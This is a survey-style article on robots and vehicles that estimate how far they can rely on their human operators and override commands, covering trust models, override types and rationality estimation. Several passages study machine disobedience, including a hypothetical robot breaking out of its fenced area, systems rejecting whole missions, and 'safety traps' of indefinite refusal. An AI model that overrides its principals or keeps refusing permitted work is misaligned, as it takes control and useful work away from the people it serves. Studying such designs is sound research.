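# Robots That Judge Their Human Operators and Override Their Commands

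## What it means for a robot to trust a person and to override one

Robots and vehicles do not always do exactly what people tell them. A car may brake while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator, a surgical robot may resist the surgeon's hand near a blood vessel, and a household robot may stop to ask whether its owner meant what she said. The operator is the person whose commands or hand movements direct the machine. Some designers also have the machine estimate how much it can rely on the operator and adjust how much of the operator's input it follows accordingly. The subject draws on robotics and vehicle engineering, on psychology for its idea of trust, and on AI safety theory for the question of when a machine should obey.

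*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car. The car should let its owner take over when she tries to because it is driving too fast in the snow, but it should not hand over control when a child switches on manual mode by accident. The instruction is the same in both cases, so a car that always obeyed would wrongly give the child control, while one that always followed its own judgement would keep driving at the dangerous speed that judgement had chosen. The car can only tell the two cases apart by using information beyond the instruction, such as what it knows about the person or what it can predict about the next few seconds.

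### Trust and trustworthiness

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness of one party, the trustor, to be vulnerable to the actions of another, the trustee. The trustor expects the trustee to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the trustee.

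Vulnerability is central to this definition, and it lets Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody will want to bring him any. Similarly, a robot might accurately predict that its operator will steer too hard to the left, and that prediction is a reason to rely on the operator less.

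In Mayer and colleagues' model, three qualities of the trustee invite trust: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so colleagues may trust an engineer with a technical analysis but send somebody else to talk to an important customer. Benevolence is a wish to do the trustor good for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor accepts. The trustor in the model also has a general propensity to trust, which determines how they treat a stranger before they have any evidence. A robot needs some equivalent, even if it is only a starting value for a new user.

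A person's trustworthiness, meaning how reliable they actually are, can differ from how reliable someone believes them to be. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) describe their survey of parents about robotic exoskeletons for children with impaired mobility. Most parents expected their children to use the device for risky things like running, jumping or climbing, and 62% said they would typically or completely trust the child to handle any risky situation. The children's average age was under nine. The survey measured the parents' trust but not how well the children would cope, and the two could differ. A robot's estimate of its operator can be wrong in the same way.

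Wagner and colleagues wanted a definition that a robot could compute with, so they replaced willingness with belief. They define trust as the trustor's belief that the trustee will act to reduce a risk the trustor has taken. Their example is the trust fall, in which one person leans back and another is supposed to catch them. Whether to lean back depends on how bad it would be to hit the ground, how likely the partner is to let that happen, and how risk-averse the person leaning is. A program can represent these factors as numbers more easily than it can represent willingness.

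Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, use "artificial trust" for a robot's estimate of how far it can rely on a person or another agent. "Natural trust" is the person's trust in the robot, which the robot may also try to estimate. Their review began with 1,916 papers from 2013 to 2023, of which only 101 offered an experimentally tested mathematical model of either kind of trust. A bidirectional trust model represents both kinds at once. Zonca and Sciutti (2021), in *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?*, argue for this two-way view because people's trust in a robot may depend on the trust the robot shows in them.

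Not everyone accepts this use of the word "trust." *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) defines trust as a mutual commitment and objects that social roboticists have had to work with an impoverished, one-way version of it. The roboticists it quotes concede that robots cannot currently return a person's trust, but think this is irrelevant to whether the person can trust the robot. The objection is serious for understanding trust between people, but it matters less for the study of overrides. Artificial trust is a stored estimate that changes what a machine does with a command, and the term need not imply any feeling or commitment on the machine's part.

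It is less clear whether an ordinary obedient robot trusts its operator. According to *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), designers mostly model the person's trust in the robot and leave out the robot's trust in the person. This may mean either that the robot trusts the person without limit, or that it does not trust the person at all and has to verify every action, which slows the work down. Wagner and colleagues would probably resist the first description, because they think a trustor must recognise an alternative. On their view, somebody who leans back because they see no other option has not shown trust. By that standard a robot that can only obey shows no trust, however much risk its obedience brings. Artificial trust is useful in machines that check only some commands, or that check some people more closely than others.

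### What counts as an override

An override is any case in which a robot does something other than what its operator commanded. Overrides can happen in teleoperation, where the operator directs the robot from a distance through a joystick, console or similar controls, and in shared control, where the robot's motion depends on both the operator's input and the robot's own computation. The two are often combined. Milli and colleagues point out that in assistive teleoperation the robot acts on an inference about what the person intends instead of directly executing their noisy input. This kind of override can be continuous, with no single moment at which the robot steps in.

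One can rank the possible interventions by how much of the operator's command survives.

The weakest intervention is a warning. It leaves the command intact, so it is not yet an override on its own, but designers often place one just before something stronger. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), on automatic emergency braking, the system warns the driver in a "collision warning phase" directly before it brakes. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, gives the example of prescribing software that alerts a physician to a dose that looks wrong.

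The next step is delay, in which the machine holds the command back while it asks a question or waits for confirmation. Mirsky suggests that a service robot may do better to interrupt its owner and ask for clarification than to carry out the wrong task, though people find frequent interruptions intrusive.

The machine may also carry out a modified version of the command. Mirsky cites a wheelchair by Jiang, Warnell and Stone that combines the user's instructions with a standing goal of safe navigation. The user still chooses roughly where to go, but the wheelchair may change the path.

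A robot that rejects a command carries out no part of it. The standard example is a guide dog that refuses to step into a road when its blind handler tells it to go forward. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this as a formal game in which the handler proposes an action and the dog either obeys or disobeys. If it disobeys, the two stay where they are. Hornig and Mirsky also describe "safety traps", in which the assistant can keep refusing harmful proposals indefinitely while the person never reaches the goal.

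In the strongest form of override, the machine replaces the command with its own action. A car does this when it brakes while the driver is still accelerating, and a guide dog does the same when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. Under the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, a car's help may range from warnings to temporary control of steering and speed to avoid a collision, and the driver remains responsible throughout.

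This ranking is based on what happens to the command, so it is a poor guide to the harm an override might cause. Delaying a driver's command by half a second while the driver is swerving around a lorry might do far more harm than replacing the command of a driver who has not noticed the lorry. Mirsky instead ranks machines by how much autonomy they have, and the upper end of that scale goes beyond overriding commands. A warehouse robot might break out of its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. At the top, a fully autonomous system would reject its whole mission. Mirsky notes that disobedience at these levels is uncommon in current systems.

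Some departures from a command are not deliberate overrides. A factory arm that halts mid-routine because a motor has failed may look disobedient, but Mirsky classes this as merely perceived disobedience. A robot that mishears "the left shelf" as "the last shelf" and puts the box there is still trying to comply. We can distinguish these cases from deliberate overrides by asking what the machine would have done in different circumstances. A guide dog that refuses to cross in traffic would have crossed an empty road on the same command. The arm with the failed motor would not have moved for any command, and the robot at the shelves would have gone to the left one if it had heard correctly. An onlooker often cannot answer this question without the machine's internal records.

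A false alarm still counts as an override. A car that brakes hard for a shadow has made a mistake, but its system responded to the bad reading as its designers intended.

Mirsky, writing alone and with Hornig, adopts the point made by Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz that an agent must be able to understand and follow an instruction before it can disobey it. Overriding an instruction requires less. A speed limiter that cuts off every command above a fixed value changes what the operator gets without any representation of what the operator is trying to achieve.

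One might also object that a machine can never really disobey, since its developers programmed it to refuse. Mirsky answers that the machine disobeys its user, not its developers. That seems right. When a car brakes against its driver's wishes, it is doing what its manufacturer decided, so an override is often one person's earlier decision prevailing over another person's present one.

### Three grounds for overriding

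A machine may override a person because of the person's record or present state, or because of the predicted result of the particular command, and each reason requires different evidence.

Judging a person by their past record is the closest a robot comes to trust in the ordinary sense. Vinanzi and colleagues give the example of a service robot that helps somebody set a table. The robot learns that this person often drops dishes and stops trusting them with that task. It then offers to carry the dishes itself and suggests that the person bring the cutlery, which it still trusts them to carry. The judgement is limited to one domain, as Mayer and colleagues would expect, and concerns only ability. Vinanzi and colleagues also mention shop surveillance robots that might use trust estimates to pick out suspicious behaviour, which is closer to judging integrity. A record takes time to build up,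 and judging people by it can be unfair to those who have improved.

A person with an excellent record can still fall asleep. Euro NCAP, the European car safety testing programme, includes a test called "Unresponsive Driver Intervention" in its protocol for assisted driving, with a run at 80 km/h. The test concerns whether the driver is responding now. A machine that checks for drunkenness also judges the person's current state, and in both cases the reason for overriding ought to lapse once the person is awake or sober again. The weak point is that the machine can misread the signs, since a driver who sits very still may be concentrating.

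Automatic emergency braking uses neither of these. It brakes when it predicts that the car is about to hit something, without assessing whether the driver is careful or reckless. Likewise, the guide dog at the kerb refuses because of the approaching car, not because its handler has chosen badly before. A robot can also predict danger beyond the immediate command. Mirsky imagines a guide robot that could safely take the next turn its handler asks for, but predicts that the route leads to a crossing the handler cannot safely manage, and so proposes another way.

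Most overrides in service are probably of this last sort. Mirsky writes that existing autonomous systems enforce safety through hard constraints on what they can do, and a hard constraint applies to everybody. Vinanzi and colleagues describe computational trust as a field still in early development, and report that models of people's trust in robots seldom influence how a robot behaves. These statements are not counts of machines in use, but they suggest that robots that override people because they have learned to distrust them are, for now, found mostly in laboratories.

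The grounds can overlap in practice. A machine could check commands more strictly when they come from a person with a poor record, and a run of strange commands might be evidence that the operator is unwell. In the case of the child in the self-driving car, any of the three grounds could lead to the right answer. The car might keep manual mode locked for anybody it does not recognise as a licensed driver, detect that nobody is holding the wheel, or predict that it would leave the road within seconds with no one steering.

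The case of the owner in the snow is harder. Her record and her state may both be good, in which case neither gives the car a reason to resist her. A check on the command itself would also let her through if the car blocks only commands that it predicts will cause harm. But if the car blocks any command that looks worse than its own plan, it will refuse hers, because it is judging her command against the plan she wants to correct.

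## Estimating an operator's reliability from past performance

A robot that judges its operator by their record has to estimate what the person will manage next. The success rate alone is not enough, because someone who has carried a hundred plates without dropping one may still be unable to carry a full tray. The robot also needs to know how hard the new task is compared with the earlier ones.

### A model of skills and tasks

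Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, rate tasks and people on the same scale, with every skill running from 0 to 1. A task requires a certain level of each skill, and a person has a certain level of each, which the robot cannot observe directly. In their model, a person and a robot work through a series of tasks. One of them performs each task alone and either succeeds or fails. The robot's trust in the person for a given task is the probability that the person will succeed at it.

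The robot stores a lower bound L and an upper bound U on a person's skill, and treats every level between them as equally likely. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues call this probability distribution a belief. For a stranger, L is 0 and U is 1, which covers every possible skill level.

Each attempt can then move one of the bounds. If the person succeeds at a task whose requirement lies between L and U, the robot raises L to that requirement, because the person has shown at least that much skill. If they fail, it lowers U to the requirement. Surprising results move a bound outwards. If the person succeeds at a task above U, the robot raises U to that task's requirement, and if they fail at one below L, it lowers L to match. Success below L or failure above U changes nothing, because the robot's estimate already predicted it.

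The model also needs a rule for how likely a person of a known skill is to succeed. For a skill s and a requirement r, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues use the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^(k(r − s))), raised to a further power that adjusts its shape. The number k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a person's skill is 0.6, the task requires 0.5 and the further power is 1. With k at 10 the chance of success is about 73%, and with k at 100 success is practically certain. (Azevedo-Sa and colleagues write k as β, a letter that other researchers use for how closely a person's choices follow what is best for their aim. The two quantities are unrelated.)

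A gentle curve suits human trustors, whose judgements are fuzzy. For a robot, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues let k grow without limit, which makes the robot "infinitely pragmatic". The person then succeeds if their skill is above the requirement and fails if it is below, and the only remaining uncertainty is about what their skill is. Trust becomes the share of the range between L and U that lies above the requirement:

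trust = (U − r) / (U − L)

Trust is 1 if the task's requirement, r, is at or below L, and 0 if it is at or above U. For an operator the robot has never met, trust is 1 − r, so it would be 0.7 for a task that requires 0.3.

For example, a household robot might share kitchen work with a person and rate each job by how steady a hand it requires. The person safely carries a plate (0.4), drops a full tray (0.8), safely carries some glasses (0.6) and then drops a stack of bowls (0.5).

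| After this attempt | L | U | Trust for the bowls (0.5) | Trust for the glasses (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success at 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Failure at 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Success at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.67 |

After the first two attempts, trust for the bowls is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.75. After all four, trust for the glasses is (0.8 − 0.6) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 2/3.

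In the last row, the robot's trust in the person to carry bowls is still 1, even though the person has just dropped them. This is because the failure lowered L only to 0.5, and the formula gives full trust for any task at or below L.

The order of events also matters more than it should, because the same four attempts with the same results can produce different levels of trust. Suppose the person had dropped the bowls before carrying the glasses. U would have fallen to 0.5 and then risen to 0.6 after the success with the glasses, while L stayed at 0.4. Trust for the glasses would be 0 instead of two thirds, even though the person had just carried them safely.

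Azevedo-Sa and colleagues offer an alternative for robots with a longer history of the operator's attempts. The robot groups the attempts by the skill they required, calculates the success rate in each group, and chooses the bounds whose predictions come closest to those rates. The order of the attempts doesn't change the success rates, so it doesn't affect the estimate. However, the robot needs many attempts, spread over easy and hard tasks, before the rates are informative.

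When there is more than one skill, the robot multiplies its trust in the operator on each, assuming the skills are independent. Trust of 0.75 on one skill and two thirds on another gives 0.5 overall. Overall trust therefore falls as the number of skills grows, and ten skills at 0.9 each give about 0.35.

If a task requires several skills, it can also be unclear which one a person lacked when they failed. The step-by-step rule counts the failure against all of them. Suppose delivering a tray requires a steadiness of 0.7 and a memory of 0.2, because the person has to remember which table it is for. A new helper drops the tray. The rule lowers the upper bound on steadiness to 0.7, which is reasonable, but it also lowers the upper bound on memory to 0.2, though dropping a tray is no evidence of forgetfulness. The robot would then put no trust in this person for a job that needs a memory of 0.3.

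These estimates depend on someone rating the tasks sensibly. If a designer rates the glasses at 0.3 when the right rating is 0.7, anyone who drops them will look far clumsier than they are. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and count the need for them as a possible drawback of the model.

### What the experiment tested

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues ran an online experiment with 284 people, but it tested people's trust in a robot, not a robot's trust in people. Participants rated how much sensing and how much processing an automated car would need for each of four driving tasks. They then watched short videos of a simulated car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks, and after each video rated how much they trusted the car to perform the fourth.

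On a scale from 0 to 1, the capability model's predictions of those ratings were off by 0.196 on average. A model by Soh and colleagues, which estimates how similar two tasks are from the wording of their descriptions, was off by 0.220. A model similar to Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo, designed for trust in a single task, was off by 0.280. The capability model's error was about a tenth lower than that of Soh and colleagues' model, but it also used each participant's own difficulty ratings.

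Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested the robot's trust in people only in simulation. They gave a simulated trustee fixed levels of two unnamed skills and generated random tasks. The trustee was likely to succeed when both skills met a task's requirements and unlikely to otherwise. The robot's estimate came closer to the true skill levels as the number of attempts grew. This is a useful check that the calculation works when people behave as the model assumes, but the simulation left out the fatigue, learning and bad days that affect real operators.

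The simulation also did not test one of the model's main selling points, that its skill scales can represent qualities such as honesty and benevolence as well as competence. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues argue that a robot judging people has to consider all of these, but their experiment covered only sensing and processing, and the simulated skills had no meaning attached. It is hard to see how a designer would decide that a task requires an honesty of 0.6, or how a robot would distinguish a dishonest failure from a clumsy one. Other researchers approach honesty by modelling people as informants who may be mistaken or deceptive.

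### Weighted sums of performance

Designers of robot arms that work in contact with people often use a more direct method and score how the person handles the robot from moment to moment. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Model of Robot Trust in Human Co-worker for Physical Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a score for an arm that a person moves by a handlebar at its end.

The score combines five measures, each between 0 and 1. One depends on how hard the arm would have to brake to avoid hitting the nearest object. Another depends on how close the arm is to a singularity, a configuration near which its joints have to move very fast and the arm becomes dangerous and hard to predict. The other three are the smoothness of the movement, the person's muscle fatigue as estimated from the force they have applied, and their mental performance as estimated from how much of the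 time they have been in control.

Wang and colleagues treat collisions and singularities as critical measures and the rest as secondary. The score starts at a fixed floor, a weighted sum of the secondary measures can raise it to as much as 1, and the result is multiplied by both critical measures. For example, if the floor is 0.4, the weighted sum is 0.5 and both critical measures are 1, the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. If the arm is about to hit something and the collision measure is 0, the score is 0 however smoothly the person is moving.

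Trust is an average of an operator's recent scores, with older scores weighted less. If each step back in time halves the weight, an operator who scored 1 twice and then 0 has a trust of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.43. Giving past scores less weight makes the estimate fall faster after a mistake and recover faster.

With this method, the robot can revise its estimate many times within one task, while with the capability model it has to wait until the person has succeeded or failed. Faster updates matter because the robot often has to override a command before the outcome is known.

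But it is much harder to say whether the resulting number is right. Researchers who model people's trust in robots can fit their weights to questionnaires, but Wang and colleagues point out that a robot cannot fill one in. They regard sensor measurements as objective and free of human bias. Even if they are, a designer still has to choose the weights, the floor and the thresholds, and another designer could choose differently. A trust score of 0.7 cannot be checked against how often the person succeeds, as a predicted probability of success can.

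The score also doesn't separate the operator's reliability from the demands of the task. In the tests, a person guided the arm around a rectangular path shown on a screen. In one test, the person was told to go round five times as quickly as possible, so that they would exert a large force. In another, the path had obstacles and the person had to rush along one side. Wang and colleagues chose these conditions to make the measures vary, which is a sensible way to test a formula, but an operator can get a lower trust score for doing exactly what the researchers ask. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' model would at least take the harder task into account.

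All three experiments had the same single participant, so they can show how the measures respond to different ways of moving the arm, but not whether the score separates reliable co-workers from unreliable ones.

### Trust in both directions

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues call their model bi-directional because the same equations can describe a person's trust in a robot or a robot's trust in a person. The two estimates do not affect each other, but the researchers expect comparing them to matter for deciding who should be in control. They suggest that a team could use both estimates to assign each task to whoever is more likely to do it well.

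Some mutual-trust models use one formula for both partners, which usually combines how well each has performed. In one example reviewed by Vinanzi and colleagues, a robot and a person assemble LEGO bricks and divide the subtasks according to trust. In another, a person shares control of a drone that follows a ground vehicle.

*Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* rejects using the same trust formula for both partners, because people and robots differ. Between people, trust often encourages trust in return. The paper argues that a robot should often do the opposite and trust a person less when that person trusts it too much, because an overly trusting person may take risks or stop paying attention.

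In its example, a person and a robot dismantle an electric car battery. The person positions the battery and the robot loosens the screws. A person who trusts the robot too much may expect it to handle rusty or oddly shaped screws when it cannot. If the person places the battery the wrong way round, the robot may drive its screwdriver into the battery modules. A robot with low trust in the person might move more slowly or use less force until it had evidence that the person was attentive and following the safety requirements.

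The idea is plausible, but the robot has to tell excessive trust from justified trust. An operator who looks away while the robot removes ordinary screws may know that it is good at them, but if she looks away while it attempts a rusty one, she is relying on it too much. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the robot can distinguish them only if it can estimate well how likely it is to succeed with each kind of screw. Otherwise, it would rate operators as less reliable for trusting it with tasks it does well.

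The paper describes a plan whose first experiment had not yet taken place. That experiment would use mixed reality to keep inexperienced participants safe. The paper presents the robot's estimate as a way to allow for human error, not as a judgment of the person. The operator may find that distinction hard to notice when the robot slows down.

### What researchers have built and tested

Vinanzi and colleagues' review of 101 models gives a rough idea of how common each approach is. Fifty involve artificial trust, including ten that represent trust in both directions. Forty of the fifty concern robots that trust people, and 17 of those use the person's task performance as an input. Others use behavioural cues or try to predict what the person will do next. All ten bidirectional models are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same trust value, with no allowance for uncertainty.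 Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' range between L and U at least shows how much the robot has yet to learn.

The machine that did the trusting was a generic software agent with no particular body in 20 papers, a robot arm in 14, a mobile robot in six, a humanoid in five and an aerial robot in three. The seven papers that used autonomous vehicles studied only people's trust in the vehicle.

This gap is striking, given that cars already brake against their drivers' wishes and may have the same driver for years. It is slightly narrower than the count suggests, because the review also includes a 2022 model by Khattar and Eskandarian that infers a driver's state from a dataset of driving. Vinanzi and colleagues class that model as a generic agent, since no vehicle was involved.

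Of the 101 models, which cover both people's trust in robots and robots' trust in people, 55 were tested only in simulation. Thirty were tested only in real-world experiments, mostly in laboratories. Eight were tested only in online experiments, and eight in a combination of settings. Drones were mostly simulated, while arms and humanoids more often worked with real people.

The models are hard to compare because they have no shared tests. Researchers usually compare their own system with and without the trust estimate, on a task they chose. An estimate that improves the team's performance on that task might still be a poor measure of the person. Vinanzi and colleagues ask for common datasets and baselines, and suggest that users help decide what counts as a meaningful error. Their search ended in December 2023, so the counts leave out anything newer.

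### The missing evidence after an override

Once a robot acts on an estimate based on past performance, it can lose the evidence it needs to check that estimate. If it takes a task away from a person, it does not find out whether the person would have succeeded. A bank has the same problem with the loan applicants it rejects, because it never learns which of them would have repaid.

Under the capability model, the effect can be permanent. Suppose a robot watches a new person do one task without interfering, and from then on lets them attempt a task only when its trust in them is at least 0.7. The person's true skill is 0.9, but they slip and fail the first task, which requires 0.5. U falls to 0.5 while L stays at 0, so the robot will now let them attempt only tasks that require 0.15 or less. If they succeed at 0.15, L rises and the limit moves up to about 0.26. Further successes move the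 limit closer to 0.5 without reaching it. Only a success above 0.5 could raise U, and the robot never allows the attempt, so the person is permanently shut out of every task that requires 0.5 or more, despite their high skill.

The opposite mistake, trusting an operator too much, tends to correct itself. If a clumsy person succeeds by luck, the robot lets them try harder tasks, observes their failures and lowers its estimate, though the failures may do harm. Over many operators, such a robot will therefore tend to correct its unfair trust but keep its unfair distrust.

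If an operator has never attempted a kind of task, their success rate on it is undefined (zero successes in zero attempts), however long their history with other tasks. The robot has to guess from those.

Partial overrides make an operator's record harder to interpret. If a robot nudges a wheelchair away from a door frame and the user gets through, recording a success would credit the user with the robot's steering. But recording every intervention as the user's failure assumes that the robot's prediction was correct. A false alarm would then lower the robot's trust in the user, which might lead to more interventions, each recorded as another failure.

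Wang and colleagues' score also behaves strangely while the robot is in control, because parts of it change by formula. Estimated muscle fatigue falls, which is reasonable since the person is resting. The estimate of mental performance depends on the share of recent time the person has been in control, and it drops to its minimum as that share falls to zero. If the robot kept someone from the controls for long enough, that person would therefore get the lowest mental score, whatever their actual condition.

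A designer can recover some of the missing evidence. The robot can let people try when failure would do little harm, such as when the task is carrying plastic cups instead of glasses. It can also record the commands it overrides and estimate what would have happened. These estimates are fairly reliable for a wheelchair heading towards a wall, but much less so when the result depends on how other people would have reacted. Or it can give old failures less weight over time, widening the range between L and U until the person gets another chance.

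Because the capability model rates tasks by the skills they require, a robot could also learn about a person's steadiness from a different, safer task. If U is 0.5 and the person succeeds at a practice task that requires 0.7, U rises to 0.7, and a second success at that task raises L to 0.7 as well. This works only if the practice task requires the same skill at the same level, which again depends on the ratings.

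None of these options helps much in an emergency. A car that brakes to avoid a collision cannot learn whether its driver would have swerved in time, and if it waited to find out, it might be too late to brake.

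## Judging an operator by whether the commands make sense

A robot that overrides a command still receives it, so it can estimate the operator's reliability in a second way, without a record of successes and failures. It checks how well the commands fit any aim the person could plausibly have. If a wheelchair user steers steadily towards the kitchen door, their aim is obvious. If they steer left, then right, then backwards within a few seconds, no destination in the house explains it well, and the robot has reason to rely on their steering less.

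### The rationality coefficient

Researchers usually make this precise with a model called noisy rationality, which assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. The probability that a person chooses an action a is exp(βQ(a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the available actions.

Q(a) measures how good action a is for the person's aim if they take it now and then act as well as possible. For example, *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) models a person walking to a particular spot in a room. Its Q is minus the total distance the person would walk if they took a given step and then went straight to the spot, so a step towards the spot has a higher Q than a step sideways.

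The rationality coefficient, β, measures how closely the person's choices follow Q. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they become almost certain to choose the best action. Milli and colleagues make the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/β), so in their notation a large β means a random operator. Their β is 1 divided by the β used here, so the value of 2 in most of their simulations equals 0.5 here.

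β only has meaning relative to the scale of Q. If a designer doubles every Q and halves β, all the probabilities stay the same. For this reason, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, fix the overall size of the weights in the robot's scoring of outcomes before they compare one β with another.

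Suppose an operator can choose among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The robot assumes the operator is either reliable (β = 2) or erratic (β = 0.1).

| Value of the action | Chance a reliable operator chooses it | Chance an erratic operator chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 36.7% |
| 0 | 11.7% | 33.2% |
| −1 | 1.6% | 30.1% |

The robot starts out 90% sure that the operator is reliable, and then the operator chooses the worst action. The robot multiplies its belief in each type of operator by the chance that such an operator would make that choice, which gives 0.9 × 0.016 = 0.014 for the reliable operator and 0.1 × 0.301 = 0.030 for the erratic one. The reliable operator's share of the total is about 32%, which is the robot's new belief that the operator is reliable. If the operator chooses the worst action again, that belief falls to about 2.4%.

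Trust recovers much more slowly. An erratic operator is about 19 times as likely as a reliable one to choose the worst action, but a reliable operator is only 2.4 times as likely as an erratic one to choose the best. After those two bad choices, the operator would have to choose the best action seven times in a row to bring the robot's trust back above 90%. A designer can speed this up by giving old evidence less weight. Fisac and colleagues do this by moving the robot's belief slightly towards an even spread over all values of β between observations.

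### Discounting an erratic operator

The lower the robot's estimate of β, the less it learns from each command. Suppose a robot has to go left or right and is 70% sure that its operator wants it to go right. Going the way the operator wants is worth 1, and going the other way is worth 0. The operator then commands it to go left.

An operator with β = 2 would give this command 88% of the time if she wanted to go left and 12% of the time if she wanted to go right. The robot's belief that she wants to go left rises from 30% to 76%, so it obeys. With β = 0.1, those percentages are about 52% and 48%. The robot's belief rises only to 32%, so it goes right. It overrides the erratic operator because her command is too weak as evidence to make left more likely than right. The robot has no separate rule about when to disobey.

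A wrong estimate of β can therefore make a robot override someone it should have obeyed. Milli and colleagues found that a robot can avoid this problem if it has no starting belief and adopts the preferences that make the person's orders most probable. It then takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales its estimate of the preferences. But the proof assumes one person with a constant β. A robot that combines orders from two people, or from one person who is sometimes alert and sometimes exhausted, still has to know how reliable each source is relative to the other.

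### When the model stops predicting the person

Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence", because a low value shows only that the robot's model is predicting the person badly, not that the person is at fault. Their system flies a small drone through a room where somebody is walking. The drone assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities as the person moves. When low values become more likely, the area where the person might be next grows, and the drone leaves more space. It rejects any point on its path where the estimated chance of a collision is above 1%.

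Researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to three versions of a simulated drone. One estimated β, one fixed it at 0.05, which amounts to expecting almost random movement, and one fixed it at 10. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three performed about equally well. When people had to walk round a coffee spill unknown to the drone, the version that estimated β generally kept further away from them than the other two and reached its own destination sooner. When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the version that estimated β was several seconds faster.

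The people in the recordings could not react to the drone, as people in a real room can. The approach was also slow, because the robot has to repeat the calculation for every possible position of every person. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaced the full calculation with many random samples that a graphics processor handles in parallel. The system estimates β and the person's goal together and updates its predictions 125 times a second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. It was tested on a real robot that moved among several people with different goals.

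Nobody in these experiments was giving the robot commands, which makes the problem easier. The drone doesn't need to know why its predictions about a walker failed, because giving the walker more room is sensible whether they are drunk or have noticed a spill. A robot that takes commands has to decide whether to follow them, and that decision depends on why its predictions failed.

### Corrections that the robot cannot explain

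Bobu and colleagues studied a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes it to correct its path. The robot has a short list of features the person might care about, such as the cup's height above the table. After each push, it works out the gentlest push that would have changed those features by the same amount, and compares the two:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the person's actual push, u* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect, k is the number of dimensions of the push (seven for this arm), and λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. Suppose λ is 1 and the person's push has a squared strength of 10. If a squared strength of 9 would have had the same effect, β is 3.5. If a squared strength of 2 would have been enough, β is about 0.44.

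Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which is efficient, so β is high. Someone who wants the cup upright twists it, which may also lower it slightly. If the robot knows about height but not about tilt, the twist looks like a clumsy way of lowering the cup, so β is low. The less the robot believes it can explain the push, the less it changes its estimate of what the person wants, and if it is sure that it can't explain the push, it leaves the estimate unchanged.

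Twelve people corrected the arm in four tasks. In two of them, the robot's model included the feature they were correcting, and in the other two it did not. When the feature was missing from the model, a robot that estimated β ended up closer to the intended behaviour than one that assumed a fixed β and learned from every push. When the feature was included, there was no significant difference. People also reported fewer unwanted side effects from their corrections with the robot that estimated β, but they did not rate it as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, because a robot that ignores a push avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person meant.

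### Handing control back

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same quantity to decide how much a robot arm should help the person steering it. The robot estimates a separate β for each aim it knows about. It contributes more of the motion if one aim fits the person's movements well, and gives the person full control if all of them fit badly.

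The probability of the most likely goal is a poor substitute for β because the robot calculates it by comparing the known goals only with each other. Suppose the person is reaching for something that is not among the known goals, and their movement has a probability of 0.001 under one known goal and 0.00001 under another. The robot would then be 99% sure of the first goal, although neither fits. When Zurek and colleagues steered a simulated arm towards an unknown goal, the robot's belief in one of the known goals quickly approached certainty. A rule based on that belief would have taken all control away from the person, but the β for each known goal stayed low enough to leave the person in charge.

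Eleven people then steered the simulated arm with a keyboard. Zurek and colleagues compared their method with no assistance and with an older method that helps more as the arm approaches the goal it considers most likely. When the robot knew the goal, both methods reduced the person's effort. When the person wanted to reach an unknown goal or pour from a cup, the older method pulled them towards the wrong place, while their method, which estimated β, performed about as well as no assistance. The robot then learned each new task from five demonstrations by each participant and could help with it, which clearly reduced the effort of pouring. The sample was small and mostly technical, and a keyboard is easier to use than a joystick attached to a real arm.

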